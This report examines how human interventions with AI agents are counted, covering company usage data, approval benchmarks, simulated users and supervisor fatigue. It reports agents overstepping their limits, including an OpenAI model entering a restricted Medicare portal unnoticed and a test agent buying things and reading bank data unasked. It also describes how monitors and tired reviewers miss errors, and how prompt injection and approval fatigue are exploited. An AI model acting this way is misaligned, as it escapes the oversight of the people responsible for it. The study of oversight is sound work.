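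The difference affects how closely an engineer has to supervise an agent. If the agent needed one intervention in eight hours of running time, she could leave it alone for most of a day. If it did the same work in 40 minutes, she would be needed within the hour. OpenAI doesn't report how long the agents took on these tasks, so readers can't calculate a mean time between interventions from its figure.

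The figure also counts tasks rather than interventions, so a task with one short hint counts the same as one with 20 corrections. It includes only successful tasks, so it leaves out interventions on tasks the agent failed.

#### Tasks with uncertain outcomes

An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome, and the agent succeeds on 40 of the other 70, with an intervention in 22 of those 40. The published share of successes that involved an intervention would be 55%. If 20 of the uncertain tasks actually succeeded, the share among all 60 successes could be anywhere from 37%, if nobody intervened in those 20, to 70%, if somebody intervened in all of them.

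Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which way the figure is biased. Uncertain tasks may be mostly open-ended research with no test to pass, where people probably steer more, but they may also include small jobs that the agent finished and nobody commented on. The figure describes research work with checkable results, which tends to be easier for agents. OpenAI also left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which makes the charts less noisy. It calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

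#### Ramez Naam's reading

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam examines OpenAI's charts of work done without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without an intervention only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the rate fell to 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that July was similar to the January-to-July period as a whole. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam extrapolates from a general index of AI capability to estimate about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the 15-minute figure for real research tasks.

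He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for agents than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledges that the tasks differ. The argument's main weakness is that an intervention doesn't prove the agent needed help. Nobody can step in during METR's tests, but at OpenAI, a task no longer counts as done without help if a researcher changes her mind or adds a detail the agent didn't need.

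Using an 80% threshold makes this problem worse. An agent that often completes jobs of several hours can't be failing five-minute jobs because of their length, so many of the failures on short tasks probably come from vague requests, broken tools or users who joined in. If these cause about one task in seven to fail, whatever its length, the success rate starts at about 86% and soon drops below 80% as tasks get longer, however good the agent is at long tasks.

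Naam addressed part of this objection in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He adjusted OpenAI's newer data for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and still got only 16 minutes at 80%. He read about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. That chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data of this quality.

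His practical point holds even if the benchmark comparison doesn't. An agent that gets through 86% of short tasks unaided would complete 20 in a row without help only about 5% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent. That would be a serious obstacle for a company hoping to leave agents unattended on long projects, whoever was to blame for the interruptions.

#### The November update

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November, in a sequel that is also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

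| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled, while Naam's 80% figure was about the same as in September. Both describe the same company's agents, though OpenAI had changed its method and Naam had added his adjustments. Applying a 50% threshold to the October figures would probably give a horizon of around two hours instead of 16 minutes. An agent's horizon therefore depends on how often failure or interruption is tolerated.

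The remaining tasks, 54% of the shorter group in October, include both failures and successes that needed help. This measure counts an agent that got stuck the same as one that needed a one-line answer, so it can't replace the September figure on interventions.

OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This effect could be considerable, because success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a team split its requests evenly between monitoring and writing that code, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of requests, the rate would reach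 63% with the same agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also hand over harder work, which could hide real progress.

Work that appears finished can also contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, so agents need close supervision, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. How many of these mistakes the classifier catches depends on how many have been found by the time it runs.

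### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has also published an estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index, announced on 17 September 2026, uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

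Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and Slack messages of July 2026 and organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude researched how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Anthropic grades the same list each time, a change in the index can't come from staff bringing different work, which is an advantage over counts from everyday use.

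An index of this kind doesn't count interventions. The engineer's day with twenty bug reports would probably qualify as AL4 whether she stepped in once or ten times, because the agent did most of the work while she supervised. The boundary between levels can also exaggerate change. If many kinds of work were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of them into AL4 by August. Claude graded its own role, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. It is hard to say in which direction that interest might bias the result, since a high number is good advertising but also alarms the public.

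Naam seems to go too far in treating the empty top level, AL5, as evidence that AI never completes research tasks autonomously at Anthropic. AL5 requires an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without people, so an agent that only finishes an assigned task without help doesn't reach it. This is why Anthropic can report no fully autonomous work while OpenAI reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

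Anthropic released figures on automatic monitoring at the same time. One system checks what the company's agents are about to do. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person, or some 220 a month. As with the AI delegator in the Reboot translation system, counting only human interventions would miss nearly all interventions.

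### What usage data can and can't show

Usage data is best at showing change over time in one product. With hundreds of thousands of sessions, random variation is small, and the margins of error for Anthropic's figures by complexity are under one percentage point. Changes over short periods are the easiest to explain. If interruptions doubled the day after an update, the update would be the likely cause, because users and their tasks would not have changed much overnight. A slow decline over five months is harder to explain because users, tasks and other factors could also have changed.

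The figures don't allow a comparison between companies because the companies use different measures. The engineer's twenty bug reports illustrate this, assuming that the agent solved every bug except the one she fixed herself. Anthropic's measure would give four interventions per session if she did all the work in one session, or 0.2 if she opened a new session for each bug. OpenAI's September measure would give 11%, because two of the 19 successful tasks involved an intervention. Its November measure would give 85%, because the agent completed 17 of the 20 tasks on its own.

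The tasks in usage data also change over time. In Anthropic's expertise study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October and April, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. The study excluded work that people leave to run without an interactive session, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. If users move the jobs that the agent does most reliably into the background, the remaining sessions will be those that need a person, and the intervention rate could rise because the agent has improved.

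Intervention rates can also change because the users change. Anthropic could partly account for this by following individual accounts, but someone who has used an agent for six months is also better at asking for things. Separating the agent's improvement from the user's would require giving the old model to experienced users or the new one to beginners, and companies rarely keep an old version in general use for that purpose.

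The most serious gap in these counts is that they miss errors nobody notices. Suppose Claude made six errors per session from August to December 2025. If Anthropic's staff caught 90% of them in August, they would have intervened 5.4 times per session. If they had relaxed and caught only 55% in December, they would have intervened 3.3 times, which matches the published fall exactly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because success on hard tasks also doubled. But Claude judged that success from the sessions themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges in its expertise study that it can't see whether people used the code or threw it away.

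## Benchmarks that count the human help an agent needs

When an intervention rate changes in usage data, the cause may be the agent, its users or their tasks. A benchmark removes some of this confusion by giving every agent the same tasks and the same rule for when a person steps in. It also has an answer key, so an error that nobody corrected can still show up as a failed task. Most benchmarks make agents work alone, and none of the twelve reliability metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose counts human help, but since early 2025 several research groups have built tests that count it.

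### Approvals under a security rule

Many agents ask permission before every consequential action, such as sending an email. One reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, test a rule that asks less often. Software around the agent labels all data as trusted (such as the user's own request) or untrusted (such as an incoming email), and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The rule then works as follows:

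- Actions without consequences, such as looking something up, always go ahead.
- A consequential action goes ahead if the agent chose it using only trusted data.
- Sending data out also goes ahead if every recipient already has permission to read it.
- Everything else needs a person's approval.

For example, a user might ask an agent to work through a to-do list that a colleague emailed her. The email is untrusted, so once the agent has read it, she has to approve each of the ten consequential items on the list separately. If she can vouch for the whole email instead, she approves only once, but she has to judge the entire list at once.

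If vᵢ is the number of approvals that task i needs, the paper's two measures are:

- HITL load = the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks
- TCR@k = the number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k / the number of all tasks

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". No person takes part in the test. Every action that needs approval goes ahead without it, and the researchers count them afterwards.

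The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The basic agent asks before every consequential action, and a second version adds the labels and the rule. FIDES, an earlier system, also hides untrusted text from the agent unless the agent chooses to read it. Prudentia, their own design, takes the rule into account when it plans and can ask the user to vouch for a document. The table shows averages over five runs with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

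| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With any number | Approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with the rule | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The two basic agents completed the same share of tasks with each of the four models tested, including GPT-5, so they appear to be the same runs counted under two rules. With o3-mini, a smaller model, the new rule cut approvals by a third, from 48.2 to 32.4, though the agent apparently did nothing differently.

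The total also doesn't show how approvals are spread across tasks. FIDES completed far more tasks without approval than the basic agent with the rule, but its total number of approvals was about the same, so the tasks that needed approval took about a third more approvals each.

Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, it completed 61.4% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent.

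Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged between 1 and 3.65, depending on the model and website. But WASP has only two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires the agent to read what other users wrote, so Prudentia's result is due to the tasks at least as much as to the agent.

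The rule also covers only security. If an agent misreads the user's own instructions and pays the wrong amount, the payment could go through without approval. Kolluri and colleagues say the rule can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on the model's other mistakes.

### Completion under a budget of approvals

An agent that does best with no approvals may not do best when a person is available. Here are two invented agents, each given 100 tasks:

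| Approvals allowed per task | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 70% |
| 2 | 66% | 85% |

X is the better choice for an employer who wants work done overnight with nobody to ask, since it would finish 60 tasks to Y's 40. Y is slightly better if a clerk can answer one request per task, and it finishes 19 more tasks than X if she can answer two.

Y needs 60 approvals for its 85 completed tasks (30 tasks with one and 15 with two), while X needs seven. Y therefore needs 53 more approvals to complete 19 more tasks, or about 2.8 per extra task. At two minutes per approval, each extra task takes about six minutes of the clerk's time, which is worthwhile if the task would take her half an hour.

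Like the HITL load, this calculation leaves out failed tasks. If the clerk also used both approvals on every unfinished task, X would need 75 approvals and Y 90, so Y would need less than one additional approval for each extra task it completed. Kolluri and colleagues count only completed tasks because a real user would probably reject some actions and give up on a failing run. That is reasonable, but the user would have spent time on the run before giving up.

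Leaving out failures can also make a weaker agent look more independent. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a HITL load of 7.8, compared with 39.4 for the basic agent with the rule, but it completed 56.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent. Their curves cross like those of X and Y. With no approvals, FIDES completed more tasks (50.3% to 38.4%), but with one approval per task, the basic agent completed more (66.6% to 54.6%).

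### Sharing control of a browser

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that lets a person and an agent take turns on a website. The agent shows each proposed step for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the person objects, so approving a step is less work than doing it. The person can pause the agent, do some steps herself and hand control back. Each pause in which she takes over counts as one intervention, however many steps she does.

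The test used 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, and three of the paper's authors acted as the users.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 8B (a much smaller model) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the agent alone | 48% | 4% |
| Tasks completed with a person's help | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Human steps per task | 1.14 | 4.15 |

Llama, the weaker agent, needed 1.6 times as many interventions but 3.6 times as many human steps. Interventions with Llama were longer, and the person finished nearly all the tasks herself. A plain count of interventions therefore understates how much worse Llama was.

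People working without an agent completed 89% of the tasks, taking about ten steps per task. The six-point gap between them and the shared sessions with GPT-4o is fewer than two tasks out of 27, so it could easily be chance. The saving in effort is much clearer, at nearly nine steps per task. But the person still has to watch the agent take more than six steps per task, and the step counts don't include that time.

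The three authors knew the system well and may have intervened more skilfully than ordinary users would. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, a later study of 20 people using a web agent, found four styles of intervention, ranging from hands-off supervision to taking over completely. The same agent would get a different intervention count under each style.

### Simulated users

Human testers are slow and expensive, so most of the newer benchmarks replace the user with a language model.

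#### Counting corrections

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, built 109 coding tasks from recorded sessions between developers and agents, 48 of them from the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. After each turn, a simulated user reads a summary of what the agent did and either stays silent or sends a message based on what the original developer wanted. Another model then labels the messages, and the score for each run is:

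- User Correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge is a message that expresses doubt without saying that anything is wrong. Approvals, questions and new requirements don't count, so the total comes close to including only responses to the agent's errors, as a measure of reliability should.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs and needed 1.38 corrections per run, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and needed 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between corrections and the pass rate was −0.92. Some of this is expected, since the simulated user objects to the same kinds of fault that lower an agent's final score. Still, it is good evidence that the number of corrections reflects differences between agents when the tasks and the supervisor stay the same. The count separates strong models from weak ones better than it ranks similar ones. The two models that passed 58% of runs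 needed slightly more corrections (1.59) than the two that passed 52% and 55% (1.54 and 1.53).

The simulated user can't interrupt a turn or edit files, so the test contains no takeovers. Wu and colleagues also excluded the sessions where the agent needed the most help, those in which the developer wrote most of the final change.

#### Counting questions

Other tests count how often the agent asks for help. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from existing benchmark tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and let agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On 100 tasks that involve using outside software, asking questions raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.2 gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with Sonnet's 0.17, so it needed more than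 twice as many questions for the same gain.

Agents that ask for help more often sometimes do better. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and its pass rate stayed at 79%.

The number of questions also depends on what the agent believes about the user. Across 300 runs, Sonnet asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user waiting to help, but 124 when they described a busy executive. Asking also raised its average score by less with the busy executive, 16.7 points instead of 25.6. A developer could therefore halve this count by changing a sentence in the prompt, with some loss of quality.

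Many of the questions agents ask users are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about something the user had already said, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out.

#### Counting requests for judgment

*JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) puts a second AI between the agent and the user. It watches the agent work and decides when to ask the simulated user for a decision. With GPT-5.6 Sol as this go-between, Claude Opus 4.8's average score on 20 tasks rose from 59.0 to 83.1 out of 100, with 0.70 requests per task. When GPT-5.6 Sol also did the work, there were fewer requests (0.55 per task), but the score rose only from 57.2 to 62.1.

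The count also depends on which model acts as the go-between. With Opus 4.8 still doing the work, a smaller open model in that role made more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.85 per task, but added only half as many points.

Counting an agent's requests for help can also miss much of the help it receives. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent working on 162 general-assistant tasks asked a simulated user for help in 10% of them but relied on that user for the final answer in 18%.

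### How realistic the simulated person is

#### Approving and answering correctly

Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person approves every legitimate action and stops every attack. Real supervisors sometimes refuse legitimate actions or approve attacks, and tired ones may approve without reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. The paper recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people refuse or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones, with the actions blocked, to see whether reviewers notice. A benchmark could use the resulting error rates instead of assuming a perfect supervisor.

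Simulated users don't always answer correctly either. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

#### Behaving like a customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks that normally use simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which gave more information up front and complained less when something went wrong. If simulated supervisors behave the same way, tests that use them will also undercount corrections.

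Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model that simulated the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. When they compared simulated and real customers on 18 tasks, the simulations underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Some of this would happen even with perfect simulators, because the researchers sorted the tasks by their results in the simulated runs, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when tasks are repeated. The effect of changing the simulator is more worrying for anyone comparing counts from two benchmarks.

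To test their simulated developer, Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions and asked them to pick the real user. The four picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to chance. This shows that the messages look real, but not that a real developer would have sent the same number of them to a different agent.

#### Attention and fatigue

All these counts give the two-hundredth request of the day the same weight as the first. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking, but leave quantifying them to future work. If the clerk needs five minutes to get back to her own work after each interruption, she loses 100 minutes to 20 requests spread over a day, but only five if they arrive in one batch. TCR@k would be the same in both cases.

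#### Short tasks

The average AgentDojo task took between 2 and 12 turns, depending on the model and type of task, and the coding tasks in *SWE-Together* took agents between 11 and 39 minutes on average. Fei and colleagues' catalyst agent worked for two weeks. A budget of one approval per task would allow far fewer approvals per hour of work in a two-week task than in one that takes minutes.

Under the security rule, approvals may also accumulate faster in longer tasks. Once an agent has read an untrusted document, its later consequential actions need approval unless the user vouched for the document. That may mean one approval in a five-step task, but an agent that reads a web page in the first hour of a two-week project could need approval for almost every consequential action after that. Its intervention rate on short tasks would then be a poor guide to how often it would need a person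 on long ones.

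## How the supervisor changes the count

Two people can supervise the same agent on the same tasks and record very different numbers of interventions. The count depends on how many errors the agent makes, on the detection rate (the share of those errors that the supervisor notices and acts on), and on how often she steps in when she didn't need to:

- interventions = errors × detection rate + unnecessary interventions
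- missed errors = errors × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose an agent makes 10 serious errors in 100 tasks. Supervisor A checks everything and sometimes overreacts, while supervisor B mostly does other work.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by the agent | 10 | 10 |
| Errors stopped | 9 | 4 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 5 | 1 |
| Interventions recorded | 14 | 5 |
| Missed errors | 1 | 6 |

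The agent looks almost three times better under B, who let six serious errors through. Even if A switched to an agent that made half as many errors, she would still record nine or ten interventions, about twice as many as B. B's total alone isn't enough to work out how many errors the agent made or what share of them B caught. Five interventions could come from an agent that made four errors, all of them caught, or from one that made 40 under a supervisor who caught a tenth of them, with one unnecessary intervention in each case.

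The detection rate may also change with the agent. If A's new agent makes only five errors, she may relax and catch 60% of them instead of 90%. Her justified interventions then fall from nine to three, which looks like a threefold improvement, but the errors she misses rise from one to two.

### Test drivers

California's early disengagement reports included the driver's reaction time, meaning the time between the car's alert and the driver taking control. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews several studies that found an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds in these records. Ordinary drivers take about 1.13 seconds to brake. At 35 mph, a car travels 13 metres in 0.85 seconds and almost 18 metres in 1.13, so a test driver who reacted as slowly as an ordinary driver would travel over four metres further before responding. Two of the studies predicted that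 reaction times would lengthen as drivers came to trust the cars, but they did not measure such a trend. The figures cover only cases where the car raised an alarm, so they don't include the time drivers took to notice an error that the car had not flagged.

Test drivers started about half of Waymo's disengagements in a sample from 2014 to 2016, but only a quarter in a later study of California's records. That study also found that the share started by the car grew month by month. Drivers may have become less watchful, or the cars may have become better at detecting their own faults, but the records don't show which. One study found that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones, and presented this as evidence about drivers' trust. This is weak evidence because more driving in a month would raise both numbers.

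Drivers can also step in too late. Song and colleagues analysed 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. About a quarter included a disengagement, and a collision immediately followed 68% of those disengagements. These drivers noticed the danger and acted, so the log would include an intervention even though it didn't prevent the crash.

### Complacency

Psychologists use the word complacency for the loss of watchfulness that reliable automation can cause. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system dealt with engine faults and occasionally missed one. Volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when it varied. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes, and only when volunteers had other tasks to do as well. Someone who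 answers email while supervising a coding agent is also dividing their attention between tasks.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people supervising a coding agent on six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%).

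Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. If the agent made ten such errors, a typical beginner would correct about two and a typical advanced programmer about six, so the agent would look more than three times as reliable under the beginner's supervision. This may be one reason why experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new ones. However, frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference in the experiment, which included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

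In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they did something beyond running the required check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look again. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 30 of those they understood it. In four of those 30 cases, they tried to fix the problem but failed, so a log would show an attempted correction even though the error remained.

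Asking supervisors how sure they are doesn't help much in finding the errors they missed. Of the confidence ratings participants gave when they handed over a defective program, 79% were four or five out of five.

Participants' watchfulness also seems to have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but its direction fits the older research on complacency. If the pattern holds generally, supervisors will correct more of an agent's other errors when it fails visibly from time to time than when it rarely does.

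Better displays may not help supervisors catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web agent's answers were right, using either the standard record of its steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard record and 77.1% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the standard record and 4.8 with the new display. A supervisor using the new display would therefore record slightly fewer interventions while missing just as many errors.

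### Approvals and fatigue

The intervention count includes refusals of proposed actions, so it depends on the reviewer and what she can see, as well as on the agent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided whether to allow 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that has a harmless name but contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four displays, ranging from an ordinary prompt to one that spelled out the combined effect of the proposed action and the agent's earlier steps.

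| Display | Unsafe requests refused (of 120) | Safe requests refused (of 120) | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| With exact details of the action | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| With the user's instructions and a full log | 81 | 15 | 96 |
| With the combined effect spelled out | 91 | 17 | 108 |

The requests were equally dangerous throughout, but the best display produced 69% more refusals than the ordinary prompt. An agent would therefore look worse if its developer improved the approval screen. The gain from the full log to the last display could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference includes zero. Hossain and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory.

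Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and reviewers keep the same refusal rates. They would refuse about 87 requests with the ordinary prompt and about 148 with the best display. Either way, about 95% of the refusals would be unnecessary, so the count would mostly measure how cautious the reviewers were. Real reviewers would probably become less cautious after seeing so many safe requests, so they would refuse fewer requests in both cases and let more unsafe ones through.

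The product's settings also affect refusals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

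The agent did the same things in both groups, but the average person refused 4.2 excessive actions in the first and 1.9 in the second. Rules set to "never" blocked another 0.9 per person in the second group without anybody intervening. Yan recruited some of the second group later and without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The seven actions also may not all have been errors. In the first group, 88% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some were probably glad that it offered.

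#### Why more requests can mean less oversight

People who see too many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, describes one participant who clicks through repeated prompts without looking closely and another who sometimes turns them off. It also cites another source's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Like the engineer's six approvals, that figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. People may also agree with an agent's decision because they see it before making their own, a tendency that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies as anchoring bias.

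*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so there were no refusals to count. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

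*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer more actions can make an agent less safe. In an invented example, an agent attempts 500 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A reviewer who checks all 500 gets so tired that she catches only 40% of the dangerous ones, or four. If a filter sends her only the 50 most suspicious, including six dangerous ones, she catches 90% of those, or about five. The result depends on how quickly she tires and how good the filter is, but developers shouldn't assume that more approvals mean more safety.

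Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

### How long an agent can be left alone

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Neglect time resembles the mean time between interventions, but it doesn't depend on a supervisor noticing the decline, because the tester sets the acceptable level beforehand and measures performance directly. A developer can safely run this test on a coding agent that works on copies of the files, but running it on a car on a public road would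 be reckless.

Neglect time also gives a rough answer to how many robots one person can run. If each robot needs a period of attention (the interaction time) after each period of neglect, then:

- attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)
- robots per operator = 1 / attention demand

If a robot can work alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, its attention demand is one sixth, so one supervisor can run six robots. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the robots never need help at the same time and that the supervisor loses no time switching between them.

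The formula overestimates how many vehicles one driver can run if someone uses the time between interventions as the neglect time. The mail vehicle that Paz and colleagues tested in San Diego drove itself for 106 seconds between interventions, and the driver then held control for about 12.5 seconds. The formula gives 9.5 vehicles per driver, but she could run only one because she had to watch the road for all 106 seconds to know when to take over. Staffing plans for software agents that rely on intervention counts have the same problem, unless the agents reliably ask for help when they need it.

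*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) adds a measure of the delay between a robot running into trouble and the operator stepping in. The delay includes the time the operator needs to notice the problem, understand the situation and act. An operator supervising six robots will often be slow to notice, and a count of interventions doesn't show this delay.

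### A case in which nobody stepped in

The delay can last for months. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It opened files that were not public. OpenAI became aware of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, according to the Australian government's account in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, the company notified the Australian agency that runs the portal.

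The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

Nobody intervened on 18 June, so the incident would not have appeared in that month's intervention count. A careful count of missed errors published in July would also have left it out, because nobody knew about it yet. A count of missed errors therefore needs a stated cut-off, as does a count of late repairs.

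### Estimating what the supervisor missed

The formula for interventions can be turned around to estimate the number of errors:

- errors = (interventions − unnecessary interventions) / detection rate

Subtracting the unnecessary interventions and dividing by the detection rate gives (14 − 5)/0.9 = 10 for supervisor A and (5 − 1)/0.4 = 10 for supervisor B, so the two logs give the same result for the agent. The detection rate and the number of unnecessary interventions are difficult to find out, because ordinary logs contain neither.

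#### Planted errors

An employer can measure the detection rate by planting known errors in the agent's work, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends for approvals, and counting how many the supervisor catches. Suppose supervisor B catches 8 of 20 planted errors and four real ones. Her detection rate is about 40%, so the agent probably made about 10 real errors. But with only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 19% to 64%, so the agent could have made from 6 to 21 real errors. That range doesn't yet allow for chance in the four she caught.

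The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. If an employer planted errors of the easy kind but the real ones were of the hard kind, the employer would estimate from four caught errors that there were about five in total, when there were really about 50. Planting copies of past errors that somebody found late is probably the best way to avoid this, though nobody can copy errors that were never found.

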